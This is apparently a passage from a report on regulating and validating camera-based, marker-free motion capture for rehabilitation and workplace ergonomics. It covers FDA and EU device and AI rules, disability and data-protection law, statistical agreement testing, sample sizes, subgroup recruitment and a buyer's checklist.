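| Peak Motus (2003) | Gait analysis, prosthetic design, rehabilitation and physical therapy | No clinical data |
| Recovr | Arm-reaching exercises for adults, in a clinic or at home | No clinical testing |
| DARI Health (2019) | Assessment and training of movement in rehabilitation and physical therapy | Number and characteristics not given |

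The company behind Peak Motus relied on in-house tests and on the system's use by other researchers and clinicians, according to Innolitics. For Recovr, which used a Kinect depth camera, Innolitics records only software testing in support of clearance.

The maker of DARI Health presented more evidence. According to the summary on Innolitics, it named Peak Motus as the earlier device and cited a study in which joint angles from DARI and a marker-based system did not differ significantly (p = 0.33). This does not show that the two systems agree, and the summary gives no error in degrees. For example, if the differences between two systems averaged 2.6 degrees in a study of ten people, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, p would also be 0.33, but the limits of agreement would run from about 13 degrees too low to 18 degrees too high.

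The company also reported that DARI located joint centres and measured segment lengths to within 0.811 mm from one scan to the next, based on 9,120 bone segments. This is evidence of repeatability, but it does not show that the measurements were accurate. Each person supplies many segments, so the sample included far fewer than 9,120 people.

The summary does not give the participants' age, sex, body size or health, and the intended use does not limit the system to any group. A clinic could therefore use DARI as intended on a child with cerebral palsy or an adult with a prosthetic leg without knowing whether the maker had tested it on anyone similar. Recovr's intended use at least specifies adults. The maker may have given the FDA more detail than it published, but clinics have to rely on the public summary.

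### When the app suggests a diagnosis

If the company claims that its app can detect Parkinson's disease or select children for surgery, the exemption for rehabilitation devices no longer covers the app, because diagnosis is a different medical purpose. The company then needs to find an equivalent device that the FDA has already cleared. If none exists, it can ask the FDA to classify the app as a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, which usually requires more evidence.

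US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendation, and it must not analyse a medical image or a signal. An app that derives a diagnosis from video would probably fail the second condition. It might also fail the first, because clinicians can rarely see why a neural network produced a result. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warns that the more of a "black box" the software is to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a medical device.

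The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit. It recommends describing the people in the training and test data and reporting performance for relevant subgroups, which would show whether a system worked less well for older women, for example. But the guidance has little effect on prescription-only measuring tools that are exempt from submission. A clinic may not find these exempt tools on the agency's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, either, because it covers devices the FDA has authorised.

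### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not cover software for fitness and well-being. For medical software, Rule 11 sets the risk class by the decision the software informs. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that helps a physiotherapist choose exercises would therefore usually be class IIa. One that reports hip rotation to help surgeons decide whether to cut and turn a child's thigh bone would probably be class IIb or higher.

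A notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher before it is sold. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that governments authorise to check products. The maker must provide clinical evidence that suits the device's intended purpose and the patients it is meant for. The regulation also requires diagnostic and measuring devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and makers must state the limits of that accuracy.

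This is closer to an accuracy requirement than anything in the US exemption, but it lets the maker and the notified body decide what is accurate enough. A company could, for example, declare a hip error of 6 degrees and argue that this is accurate enough to follow a patient's progress.

### The AI Act's two routes to high risk

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. A medical AI product is high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessment, which, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, means class IIa or above. A workplace system can be high-risk because of how it is used. The Act lists AI that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, to assign tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour.

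A camera system that scores every worker's lifting and shows a manager which workers bend too often would fit that list. A supplier could argue that a system evaluates the job rather than the worker if it was designed to rate a workstation, deletes the video and keeps no individual scores. The law also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles individuals, for example by using their data to assess their performance at work. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) notes that suppliers who rely on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database.

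Makers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The data's statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used. Makers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination. The system's instructions must state its accuracy, including its accuracy for particular groups where appropriate.

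These duties address many of the problems with marker-free capture. A supplier that trained its network mainly on able-bodied adults would find it hard to call the data representative if it sold the system for prosthesis users. But the law does not specify how many prosthesis users the data must include. Technical standards could help, though Cooley reports that delays to them were the main reason the workplace deadline was postponed.

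Checking for bias can raise a legal problem because EU law gives special protection to information about disability or ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extends permission to use such data to employers who use high-risk systems and to makers of other AI systems. They may use it to find and correct bias only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

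A notified body reviews medical systems, but suppliers of workplace systems can usually assess their own compliance.

### When the duties start

Neither set of high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment moved the deadline for workplace systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, which may matter for some public hospitals.

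Older products may avoid the duties altogether. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards, as long as the design does not change materially. This could discourage improvements. If a supplier retrained its network in 2029 to correct an error in measuring larger bodies, regulators might consider that a significant change and apply the full duties, which the supplier could have avoided by leaving the error in place.

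### Does an ergonomic camera have to be accurate?

Workplace safety law mostly regulates what employers do about hazards, not how they measure them. US employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Congress repealed a detailed federal ergonomics standard in 2001, and no federal rule prescribes a method for scoring lifts. Some states, including California, have ergonomics rules. EU employers must assess and reduce the risks of manual handling, but they can choose the assessment method.

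An employer could therefore use an inaccurate camera without breaking a rule about cameras. But if the job were dangerous, a safe score would not necessarily protect the employer. If workers kept reporting back pain from a lift that the camera had rated as safe, the employer would find it hard to argue that it had assessed the risk properly.

Data protection law comes closer to requiring accuracy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that are inaccurate for their purpose. A worker whose record wrongly shows unsafe bends could ask the employer to correct it, but would need a way to show that the measurements were wrong.

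The employer also needs a legal basis for filming. Consent is rarely a suitable basis, because workers may feel unable to refuse. Employers will often have to formally assess the risks to workers before systematic monitoring starts. Stricter conditions apply if the data reveal something about a worker's health. The regulation also restricts the use of software to make decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal, without meaningful human involvement. None of these rules requires a study validating the system against marker-based motion capture. The United States has no comparable federal law for workplace video, so workers' rights depend largely on their state.

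### Disability discrimination

Discrimination law matters most when an employer uses the scores to judge people. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits employment tests that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Act also requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results for people whose disability affects their sensory, manual or speaking skills accurately reflect what the test is meant to measure.

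Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to lift a box in front of a camera and rejects anyone with a poor movement score. An applicant with a prosthetic arm lifts the box safely, but the software misplaces the elbow and gives a low score. The employer would struggle to defend that test, because the score reflects a tracking error rather than the applicant's ability to do the job.

A test can also count as a medical examination, which US employers may require of current employees only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has long classed range-of-motion tests that measure muscle strength and motor function as medical examinations. It is less clear whether routine filming of lifts qualifies, because it may measure posture without assessing anyone's physical condition.

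EU law bans indirect discrimination against disabled workers and requires reasonable accommodation. If a rule puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage, the employer has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. An employer will struggle to show this without evidence that the camera works for disabled workers. But workers would usually have to bring a complaint first, and may never learn that the software was wrong.

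### The United Kingdom

UK workplace law places similar duties on employers, who must assess hazardous manual handling, make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers and keep personal data accurate. The main difference is that the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a supplier of workplace scoring software has no specific duty to use representative training data unless it also sells in the EU.

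Northern Ireland follows the EU's medical device rules, but Great Britain kept rules based on older EU directives after Brexit, and the government has been working on reforms since. The older directives placed more software in the lowest risk class than Rule 11 does, and makers of products in that class can generally declare compliance themselves.

### Are the rules too heavy or too light?

Many manufacturers think the EU requires too much. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the EU's device rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The costs are hardest on small companies, which have fewer sales to spread them over. This could keep a cheap, marker-free two-phone system out of clinics that will never be able to afford a marker laboratory.

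Industry also objects to having to comply with two laws. MedTech Europe, a trade association, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that medical AI companies already have to prove clinical validity under the device rules, and that a separate AI assessment would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". This argument is persuasive where a notified body already demands evidence for every group of patients. But the AI Act regulates training data much more explicitly than the device rules do, and unrepresentative training data probably cause many of the errors in measuring people who use prostheses or wheelchairs.

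The July amendment left medical devices under both laws but lets the European Commission limit overlapping duties. It also largely moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission had proposed a similar change for medical devices in December 2025, and Taylor Wessing expects the dispute to continue in the negotiations over that proposal (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

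The European Commission is trying to make notified bodies more predictable. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes new rules on their quotations and timelines, which will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027. Notified bodies have questioned whether they have enough staff to comply.

Those who want stricter checks can point to products whose claims go beyond the published evidence. The Orthelligent VISION app, for example, lists the care of prosthesis users among its intended uses, despite its errors on prosthetic legs. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of inspection companies, welcomes progress on the EU reform but warns that fewer independent checks would create safety gaps. Its members have a financial interest in keeping these checks because they sell them, just as MedTech Europe's members have an interest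 in avoiding them.

A proposed change to Rule 11 could loosen the requirements for measuring tools. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the Commission wants to keep software with limited impact on patients from being placed in a higher class than its risk justifies. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's overall proposal, which is not yet law. If the final text put a physiotherapist's measuring app in class I, the app would no longer need a notified body's approval. It would also lose its high-risk status under the AI Act, which depends on that outside assessment, and the requirement to use representative data would no longer apply.

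## What testing should come before deployment?

Before a clinic or employer relies on a marker-free system, it needs evidence that the system's errors are small enough for the decisions it will inform. The evidence should come from people like its own patients or workers, filmed in the kind of room where staff will use the system. An app that counts squats needs little more than a comparison with counting by eye, while a system that helps surgeons choose an operation needs a full programme of tests on patients.

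Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, divide the testing of digital health sensors into three stages. Verification checks that the sensor records properly, before anyone tries it on people. Analytical validation checks that the software turns the recording into a correct measurement. Clinical validation checks that the measurement identifies or predicts the target condition in the patients it is meant for. Bakker, Barge and colleagues (2025), in *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*, added usability validation, which checks that the intended users can operate the product properly.

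Suppose a rehabilitation clinic wants to use one phone to film patients who have had knee surgery from the side as they squat. As in the earlier exercise app example, patients move on to lunges once the software measures a knee bend of 90 degrees.

### Decide how much error is tolerable

The clinic's physiotherapists judge that lunges would strain a knee that bends less than 82 degrees. A patient with a reading of 90 must therefore have a true angle of at least 82, so the software must not overestimate the angle by more than 8 degrees. A reading that is too low only delays progress, so they accept underestimates of up to 12 degrees.

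If a product sometimes read 10 degrees too high, the clinic could still use it by raising the target to 92 degrees, but more patients would have to wait.

Tracking a patient's progress requires a separate limit on measurement error. Pratapneni and colleagues cite estimates of 3.8 to 6.4 degrees for the smallest important difference in knee bending in people with osteoarthritis. For a minimal detectable change of 5 degrees, the standard error of measurement can be at most 5 / (1.96 × √2), or about 1.8 degrees.

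The clinic should write these limits down before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a limit that the product meets. Bakker and colleagues also want researchers to set pass and fail criteria in advance. Goldsack and colleagues advise against using one accuracy threshold for every product, partly because some reference measurements are better than others.

### Verify the camera

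Goldsack and colleagues suggest verifying a motion sensor by putting it on a shaking table with a known acceleration. For a camera, the maker could film a printed grid to measure lens distortion and a running timer to check that the frames are evenly spaced. The maker should repeat these tests on every phone model it supports and in the dimmest light it allows, because some phones record fewer frames per second in poor light. At 15 frames per second, a knee that bends at 200 degrees per second moves about 13 degrees between frames.

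The maker usually has to do this work because buyers rarely have access to the unprocessed data. Goldsack and colleagues say the maker should clearly describe its tests to users, including anything it did not test. *Validation of Single-Camera MediaPipe BlazePose for Knee Joint Angle Measurement* closely resembles the clinic's case, but it used a single iPhone 17 Pro, so its results may not hold for a cheaper phone.

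### Choose a reference

In analytical validation, researchers compare the software's angles with a reference measurement. Bakker, McClenahan and colleagues (2025) rank the possible references in *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation*. They put objective measurements first, especially those with an agreed professional standard, then measurements or observations by a trained professional, and then reports by patients. By this ranking, marker-based capture is a better reference than a goniometer.

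The framework allows a weaker reference only if the better one would expose participants to an unacceptable risk or does not suit the people or purpose in question. Cost and convenience are rarely good enough reasons.

The MediaPipe knee study compared the software's angles for moving knees with angles that two people had marked on the same video. The two raters agreed almost perfectly (intraclass correlation 0.999). But a camera that was not quite side-on would have distorted the angle for both the raters and the software, so the comparison could not reveal that error.

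Using an older marker-free system as the reference is also risky. Goldsack and colleagues warn that errors can build up when makers test each generation of a product against the previous one. If a phone app is within 5 degrees of Theia3D, and Theia3D is within 5 degrees of a marker-based system, the app could differ from the marker-based system by as much as 10 degrees.

Markers are a poor reference for patients with a lot of soft tissue over the thigh. Fluoroscopy, a form of X-ray video, shows the bones directly, but it exposes people to radiation and covers only a small area. A manufacturer could therefore use markers for everyone and add fluoroscopy for a small group, such as 20 larger adults. If the phone and marker measurements disagreed in that group, the X-rays would show which was wrong.

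One X-ray from the side may be a sufficient reference for a knee held still. The clinic could film patients who already need a knee X-ray. This would add no radiation, but a routine X-ray shows only one position. Ultrasound can help an operator find the bony points on a larger body, but it does not stop the markers from sliding during a squat. Some electronic prosthetic knees measure their own angle, which could serve as a reference for people who use them.

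### Why a high correlation is not enough

A correlation shows whether two sets of readings rise and fall together. If an app doubled every angle, its correlation with the true angles would be a perfect 1. Bland and Altman therefore proposed replacing correlation with limits of agreement in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*.

In the MediaPipe knee study, the correlation for squats was 0.885, but the software read 6.2 degrees too high on average, with limits of agreement from 6.5 degrees too low to 18.8 too high. The software would fail the clinic's test by a wide margin. Subtracting the average error would not be enough, because the limits would still be about 12.6 degrees on either side of zero.

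Correlations also depend on how much the true angles vary. If the error is unrelated to the true angle, the correlation between true and measured angles is

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true angles and e is that of the error. With an error of 5 degrees, the correlation is 0.71 if the true angles have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and 0.99 if they have one of 30. A maker can therefore raise the correlation by testing a wider range of positions, without making the software any more accurate.

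The same happened when the MediaPipe researchers combined squats, chair rises and standing on one leg. The correlation was 0.987 across all three but only 0.173 for standing on one leg. The researchers warn against treating the combined result as a headline figure.

Some intraclass correlations are also unaffected by a constant offset. Pratapneni and colleagues found values of 0.93 to 0.94 for knee range of motion, even though their single-camera system underestimated that range by an average of 14.65 degrees during walking.

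### Testing for equivalence

A conventional significance test assumes that two systems agree on average. A small or noisy study will often fail to disprove this, even if the systems differ a lot. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is larger than the tolerable amount, and the product passes only if the data rule this out. A small study therefore makes it harder to pass.

The simplest version tests the average difference, or bias. If a bias of up to 5 degrees in either direction is tolerable, the product passes when the whole 90% confidence interval for its bias lies between −5 and +5 degrees. This is enough for research on group averages, but an unbiased product can still be badly wrong for individual patients.

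For decisions about individuals, the clinic should apply the test to the limits of agreement. NCSS's *Sample Size for Bland-Altman Method for Assessing Agreement*, a guide from a statistics software company, describes such a rule. Two methods agree if both limits, including their confidence intervals, fall within the tolerable range. With s as the standard deviation of the differences and n as the number of people, the clinic's product passes if

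bias + 1.96s + 1.96s√(3/n) < 8

and

bias − 1.96s − 1.96s√(3/n) > −12

The last term on the left of each line is the uncertainty in the limit. It comes from a formula in Martin Bland's note *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, which gives the standard error of a limit as about √(3s²/n).

### How many people?

If the software has no bias and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the upper limit of agreement is 5.9 degrees, below the clinic's maximum of 8. The table shows how the uncertainty depends on the number of people tested.

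| People tested | Uncertainty in the limit (degrees) | Upper limit plus uncertainty (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

In a test with 17 people, the median in published studies, this good product would fail more often than not. With 30, its chance of passing would be only a little better than even, because results vary from sample to sample. The test would need about 50 people to give it an 80% chance of passing.

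The sample size in the formula is the number of people, not the number of recordings. *Direct Clinical Joint Angle Extraction from Parametric Body Model Rotation Matrices* (2026) tested a single-camera method on 720 recordings from only nine people. With a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the uncertainty in the limits would be 0.4 degrees for 720 independent measurements but 3.4 degrees for nine. The true figure lies between these, and is close to 3.4 if the error depends mainly on the person. The researchers tested the method on each person after calibrating it on the other eight, which avoids one common source of overly good results, but nine people cannot represent the range of bodies in a clinic.

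Repeatability studies also need many people. By the formula in Bland's *How can I decide the sample size for a repeatability study?*, a study that measures each person twice needs about 48 people to estimate the variation between a person's two measurements to within 20%, and about 192 to estimate it to within 10%. Only four people returned for a second session in the MediaPipe knee study, which by the same formula would give an estimate accurate only to within about 70%.

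### Which groups to recruit

The same calculation applies to each group of patients. If only 10 of 100 participants have larger bodies, the limits for that group have an uncertainty of 3.2 degrees, so readers can learn little about that group from the study.

Differences in bias are easier to detect. With a standard deviation of 3 degrees, testing 20 people in each of two groups would almost certainly reveal a 5-degree gap. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-degree gap would require about 35 people in each group. A maker with a limited budget could therefore look for large biases in many groups first, then recruit more people from any group that looks different.

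A clinic can use its own patient list to decide whom to include in the study. Its patients may be older or heavier than typical volunteers, have a swollen knee, wear a brace or use crutches. The study should also include both sexes and a range of skin tones, because good keypoint scores on photographs such as FHIBE's do not show how many degrees of error there are in the measured joint angles.

Recruiting 50 people for every combination of traits is impractical, since five yes-or-no traits make 32 combinations and would require 1,600 people. But one person can count towards several groups. A 70-year-old woman with a large build who uses crutches adds to the evidence on age, sex, build and walking aids. The sample must also include people who have some of these traits without the others, because researchers cannot tell which trait causes an error if the traits always occur together.

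Body mass index (BMI) does not show where the tissue is, so researchers need better measures of build. For a knee test, they could measure the waist, hips and mid-thigh with a tape, along with the lengths of the thigh and shank. They could use ultrasound to measure the depth of tissue over the outer hip, where both keypoints and markers are prone to error. Plotting the error against each measurement would show more than splitting people at a BMI of 30.

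Recruiting patients takes time. *Design and Development of Rehabi, a mHealth Telerehabilitation Platform* (2026) describes a test of tablet video on people with a new hip or knee. The researchers invited patients straight after their appointments, but few were eligible and willing, so only 14 took part. They also excluded anyone whose physical limitations made the exercises unsafe, which probably removed some of the patients hardest to measure. If a maker cannot recruit enough people from a group, it should say in the instructions that it has not tested the product on them.

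### Test it in the real room

Participants in the MediaPipe knee study were 20 to 22 years old and wore tight, dark trousers. They stood in front of a plain wall in even light, 2 metres from a phone on a tripod. The clinic's patients may wear loose trousers and squat beside a mirror while other people walk past.

Bakker and colleagues recommend testing first in the laboratory against the best reference, then in the real setting against a simpler one if conditions there could change the results. They also distinguish between possible causes of error. If dim light degrades the image, the maker has to verify the camera further. If staff place the phone at the wrong angle, the problem is usability. If loose trousers or a therapist's leg cause tracking errors even in a sharp, well-framed video, the maker needs to repeat the analytical validation under those conditions.

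At the clinic, staff could film each patient twice in their own clothes and twice in shorts, and measure the joint angle in a held position with a goniometer. The repeated recordings would show how much the readings vary even when the clothing stays the same. The people who will run the system should make the recordings, with only the training the maker normally provides.

Operating mistakes can ruin good measurements. Bakker and colleagues describe a Parkinson's study that lost tremor data from half its participants because someone had accidentally switched off data-transfer permissions. Instructions are the weakest protection against such mistakes, and a design that makes them impossible is better. For example, the knee app could block recording until the phone is level and the patient is side-on.

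By an old rule of thumb, testing with 5 to 10 people from each user group will reveal about 80% of such mistakes. Bakker and colleagues consider this too few people to show whether a product works for a diverse population.

For a product already on sale, they make the healthcare provider responsible for checking that the evidence fits its own use. If the maker tested the app in clinics and the provider wants patients to film themselves at home, a smaller "bridging study" can cover just that difference.

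### Let the software refuse

A system should not report a knee angle when it cannot detect the knee reliably. In the MediaPipe knee study, rejecting readings with a confidence score below 0.3 removed only 4 of the 75 squats but reduced the root-mean-square error from 25.4 to 8.8 degrees.

The software can reject readings from some people more often than from others. Across all three movements, 33 of 210 readings failed the confidence check, and three of the 15 participants accounted for 22 of those failures. One participant had only three usable readings out of 14. If the researchers had reported only the accuracy of the accepted readings, readers would not know that the system hardly worked for some people.

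A stricter cut-off does not necessarily help. Raising it to 0.5 reduced the share of usable readings from 84% to 75%, but agreement for squats barely changed. The researchers acknowledged that they chose the original cut-off during the analysis, with no documented reason for the number. A maker should set the cut-off on one group of people and test it on another.

The clinic should set two targets, one for the error in accepted readings and one for the share of patients who get a reading. It could require a reading for at least 95% of patients in every group. Networks can assign high confidence to joints that do not exist, so the maker should also show that errors are larger when confidence is low. When the app withholds a reading, the physiotherapist can use a goniometer so that the patient is still assessed.

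### Clinical validation and reporting

Even a perfectly measured knee angle may not show whether a patient is ready for lunges. To test this, a clinic could follow patients for several weeks and compare pain and swelling after lunges between those who reached 90 degrees and those who did not.

An angle that clinicians already use needs less new clinical evidence than a new score. Physiotherapists have long used knee bending to guide rehabilitation, so much of the existing research applies to a phone that measures it accurately. A "movement quality score" from 0 to 100 has no such history, so its maker has to show what the score predicts in new patients. Goldsack and colleagues similarly say that clinical evidence matters more when a measurement is so new that no reference exists.

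Clinical utility, meaning whether using the product improves patients' health, is a separate question. A randomised trial could test this by comparing patients whose physiotherapists use phone-based motion capture with patients whose physiotherapists use a goniometer.

If the software sorts patients into categories such as "ready" and "not ready", researchers can report the test using STARD-AI, a guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or changes 18 items from the 2015 version, which was not specific to AI. More than 240 researchers and other stakeholders helped develop it.

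According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should report the software version, which cut-offs they set in advance, how they chose the sample size, and how they handled unclear results. They should also report whether the people in the data resemble the intended patients.

But STARD-AI is a reporting standard and does not set a minimum accuracy. Researchers have to describe fairness assessments only "if undertaken". In one checklist filled in for a preprint, the rows for sample size and fairness are blank. A buyer can at least see from such a form what is missing.

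### Updates and monitoring

A software update can change the readings. If the new version reads 4 degrees higher than the old one, an unchanged knee that measured 80 degrees in May, before the update, would measure 84 in June, and the patient would appear to have improved.

To prevent this, the maker could keep videos of 100 or more people, with their reference angles, and run every new version on them. Because both versions would analyse the same squats, even small changes would show up, without recruiting anyone again. The maker should report the change for each group and warn clinics before the update. It must not train the software on these videos, and it has to add new ones when it supports new phones.

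Problems can also arise without an update. In the MediaPipe knee study, the software failed the confidence check in 2% of readings from the first six participants but in about 25% of readings from the other nine. The researchers could not find the cause, partly because they had not fully recorded the lighting, camera position and clothing. Clinics should record these details from the start.

*Continuous Non-Invasive Assessment of Segmental Cervical Motion*, a proposal for validating neck measurements, recommends monitoring for gradual changes in the algorithm, falling data quality and unequal performance between groups. The knee clinic could count refusals each month. If it films 60 patients a month and the app normally refuses 5% of them, it should see about three refusals. Eight or more would happen by chance in only about 1% of months, so a count that high would be a good reason to investigate.

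Staff also need to measure some patients with a goniometer every month, including patients from the groups with the least evidence, because counting refusals does not reveal a bias in the accepted readings.

### Who can do what

The maker is best placed to do the expensive testing because it can spread the cost over all its customers, but the cost is still substantial. Uhlrich and colleagues estimated that a full laboratory analysis takes more than two days of an expert's time per person. At that rate, testing 200 people would take more than 400 expert days, although measuring only knee angles would be quicker.

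A hospital with a movement laboratory could run a bridging study on 50 of its own patients and share the results with smaller clinics. A small clinic could compare the phone with a goniometer in 20 patients. If the differences had a standard deviation of 6 degrees, the clinic could estimate the average difference to within about 2.6 degrees. It would probably detect a bias as large as MediaPipe's, but could not establish narrow limits of agreement.

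An employer can use a tape measure and a scale to check a camera system that assesses lifting. The employer could film about 30 lifts at its own workstations, with volunteers of different heights and builds, and compare the camera's Lifting Index with one calculated by hand. Jobs with an index near 1 deserve the most attention. For joint angles, the employer would have to rely on the manufacturer's evidence or share the cost of a study with other companies or an insurer.

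Some uses, such as exercise games and squat counters, need much less testing. The maker could compare the system's counts with a person's for a few dozen varied users and check that the instructions are safe. Using the camera to pick out moments in a shift for an ergonomist to watch also needs less evidence, provided the ergonomist does not assume that the rest of the shift is safe. Using it to select patients for surgery, clear athletes to return to sport or judge individual workers requires all the stages, even if the law requires fewer.

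Strict testing could keep cheap tools away from patients who have no better option. As a compromise, staff could measure the first 50 patients with both the phone and the goniometer, and base decisions on the goniometer. This would take a few extra minutes per patient and give the clinic evidence about its own patients. The clinic would need to set an end date and pass criteria in advance, so that the trial does not turn into routine use by default.

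### A buyer's checklist

Sellers often describe a product as "validated", but *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* points out that the word has very different meanings. It can refer to the accuracy of a measurement or only to compliance with quality procedures. A buyer can ask more specific questions:

1. What is the product's intended use, and how does ours differ in people, movements, cameras or setting?
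2. How large an error can we tolerate in each direction, and did we decide this before seeing the results?
3. How many people did the maker test, and how many resembled ours in age, build, health and use of aids?
4. What reference did the maker use, and is it reliable for those people?
5. What are the bias and limits of agreement for our movement, with their uncertainty, in each group?
6. How often does the software refuse to give a result, for whom, and what will staff do then?
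7. Does it work with ordinary clothes, rooms and operators?
8. If it gives a score or diagnosis, does the result hold up in new people?
9. Which version did the maker test, and will it retest and warn us before updates?
10. Who will compare the readings with a second method after launch, and who can stop using the system if they are wrong?
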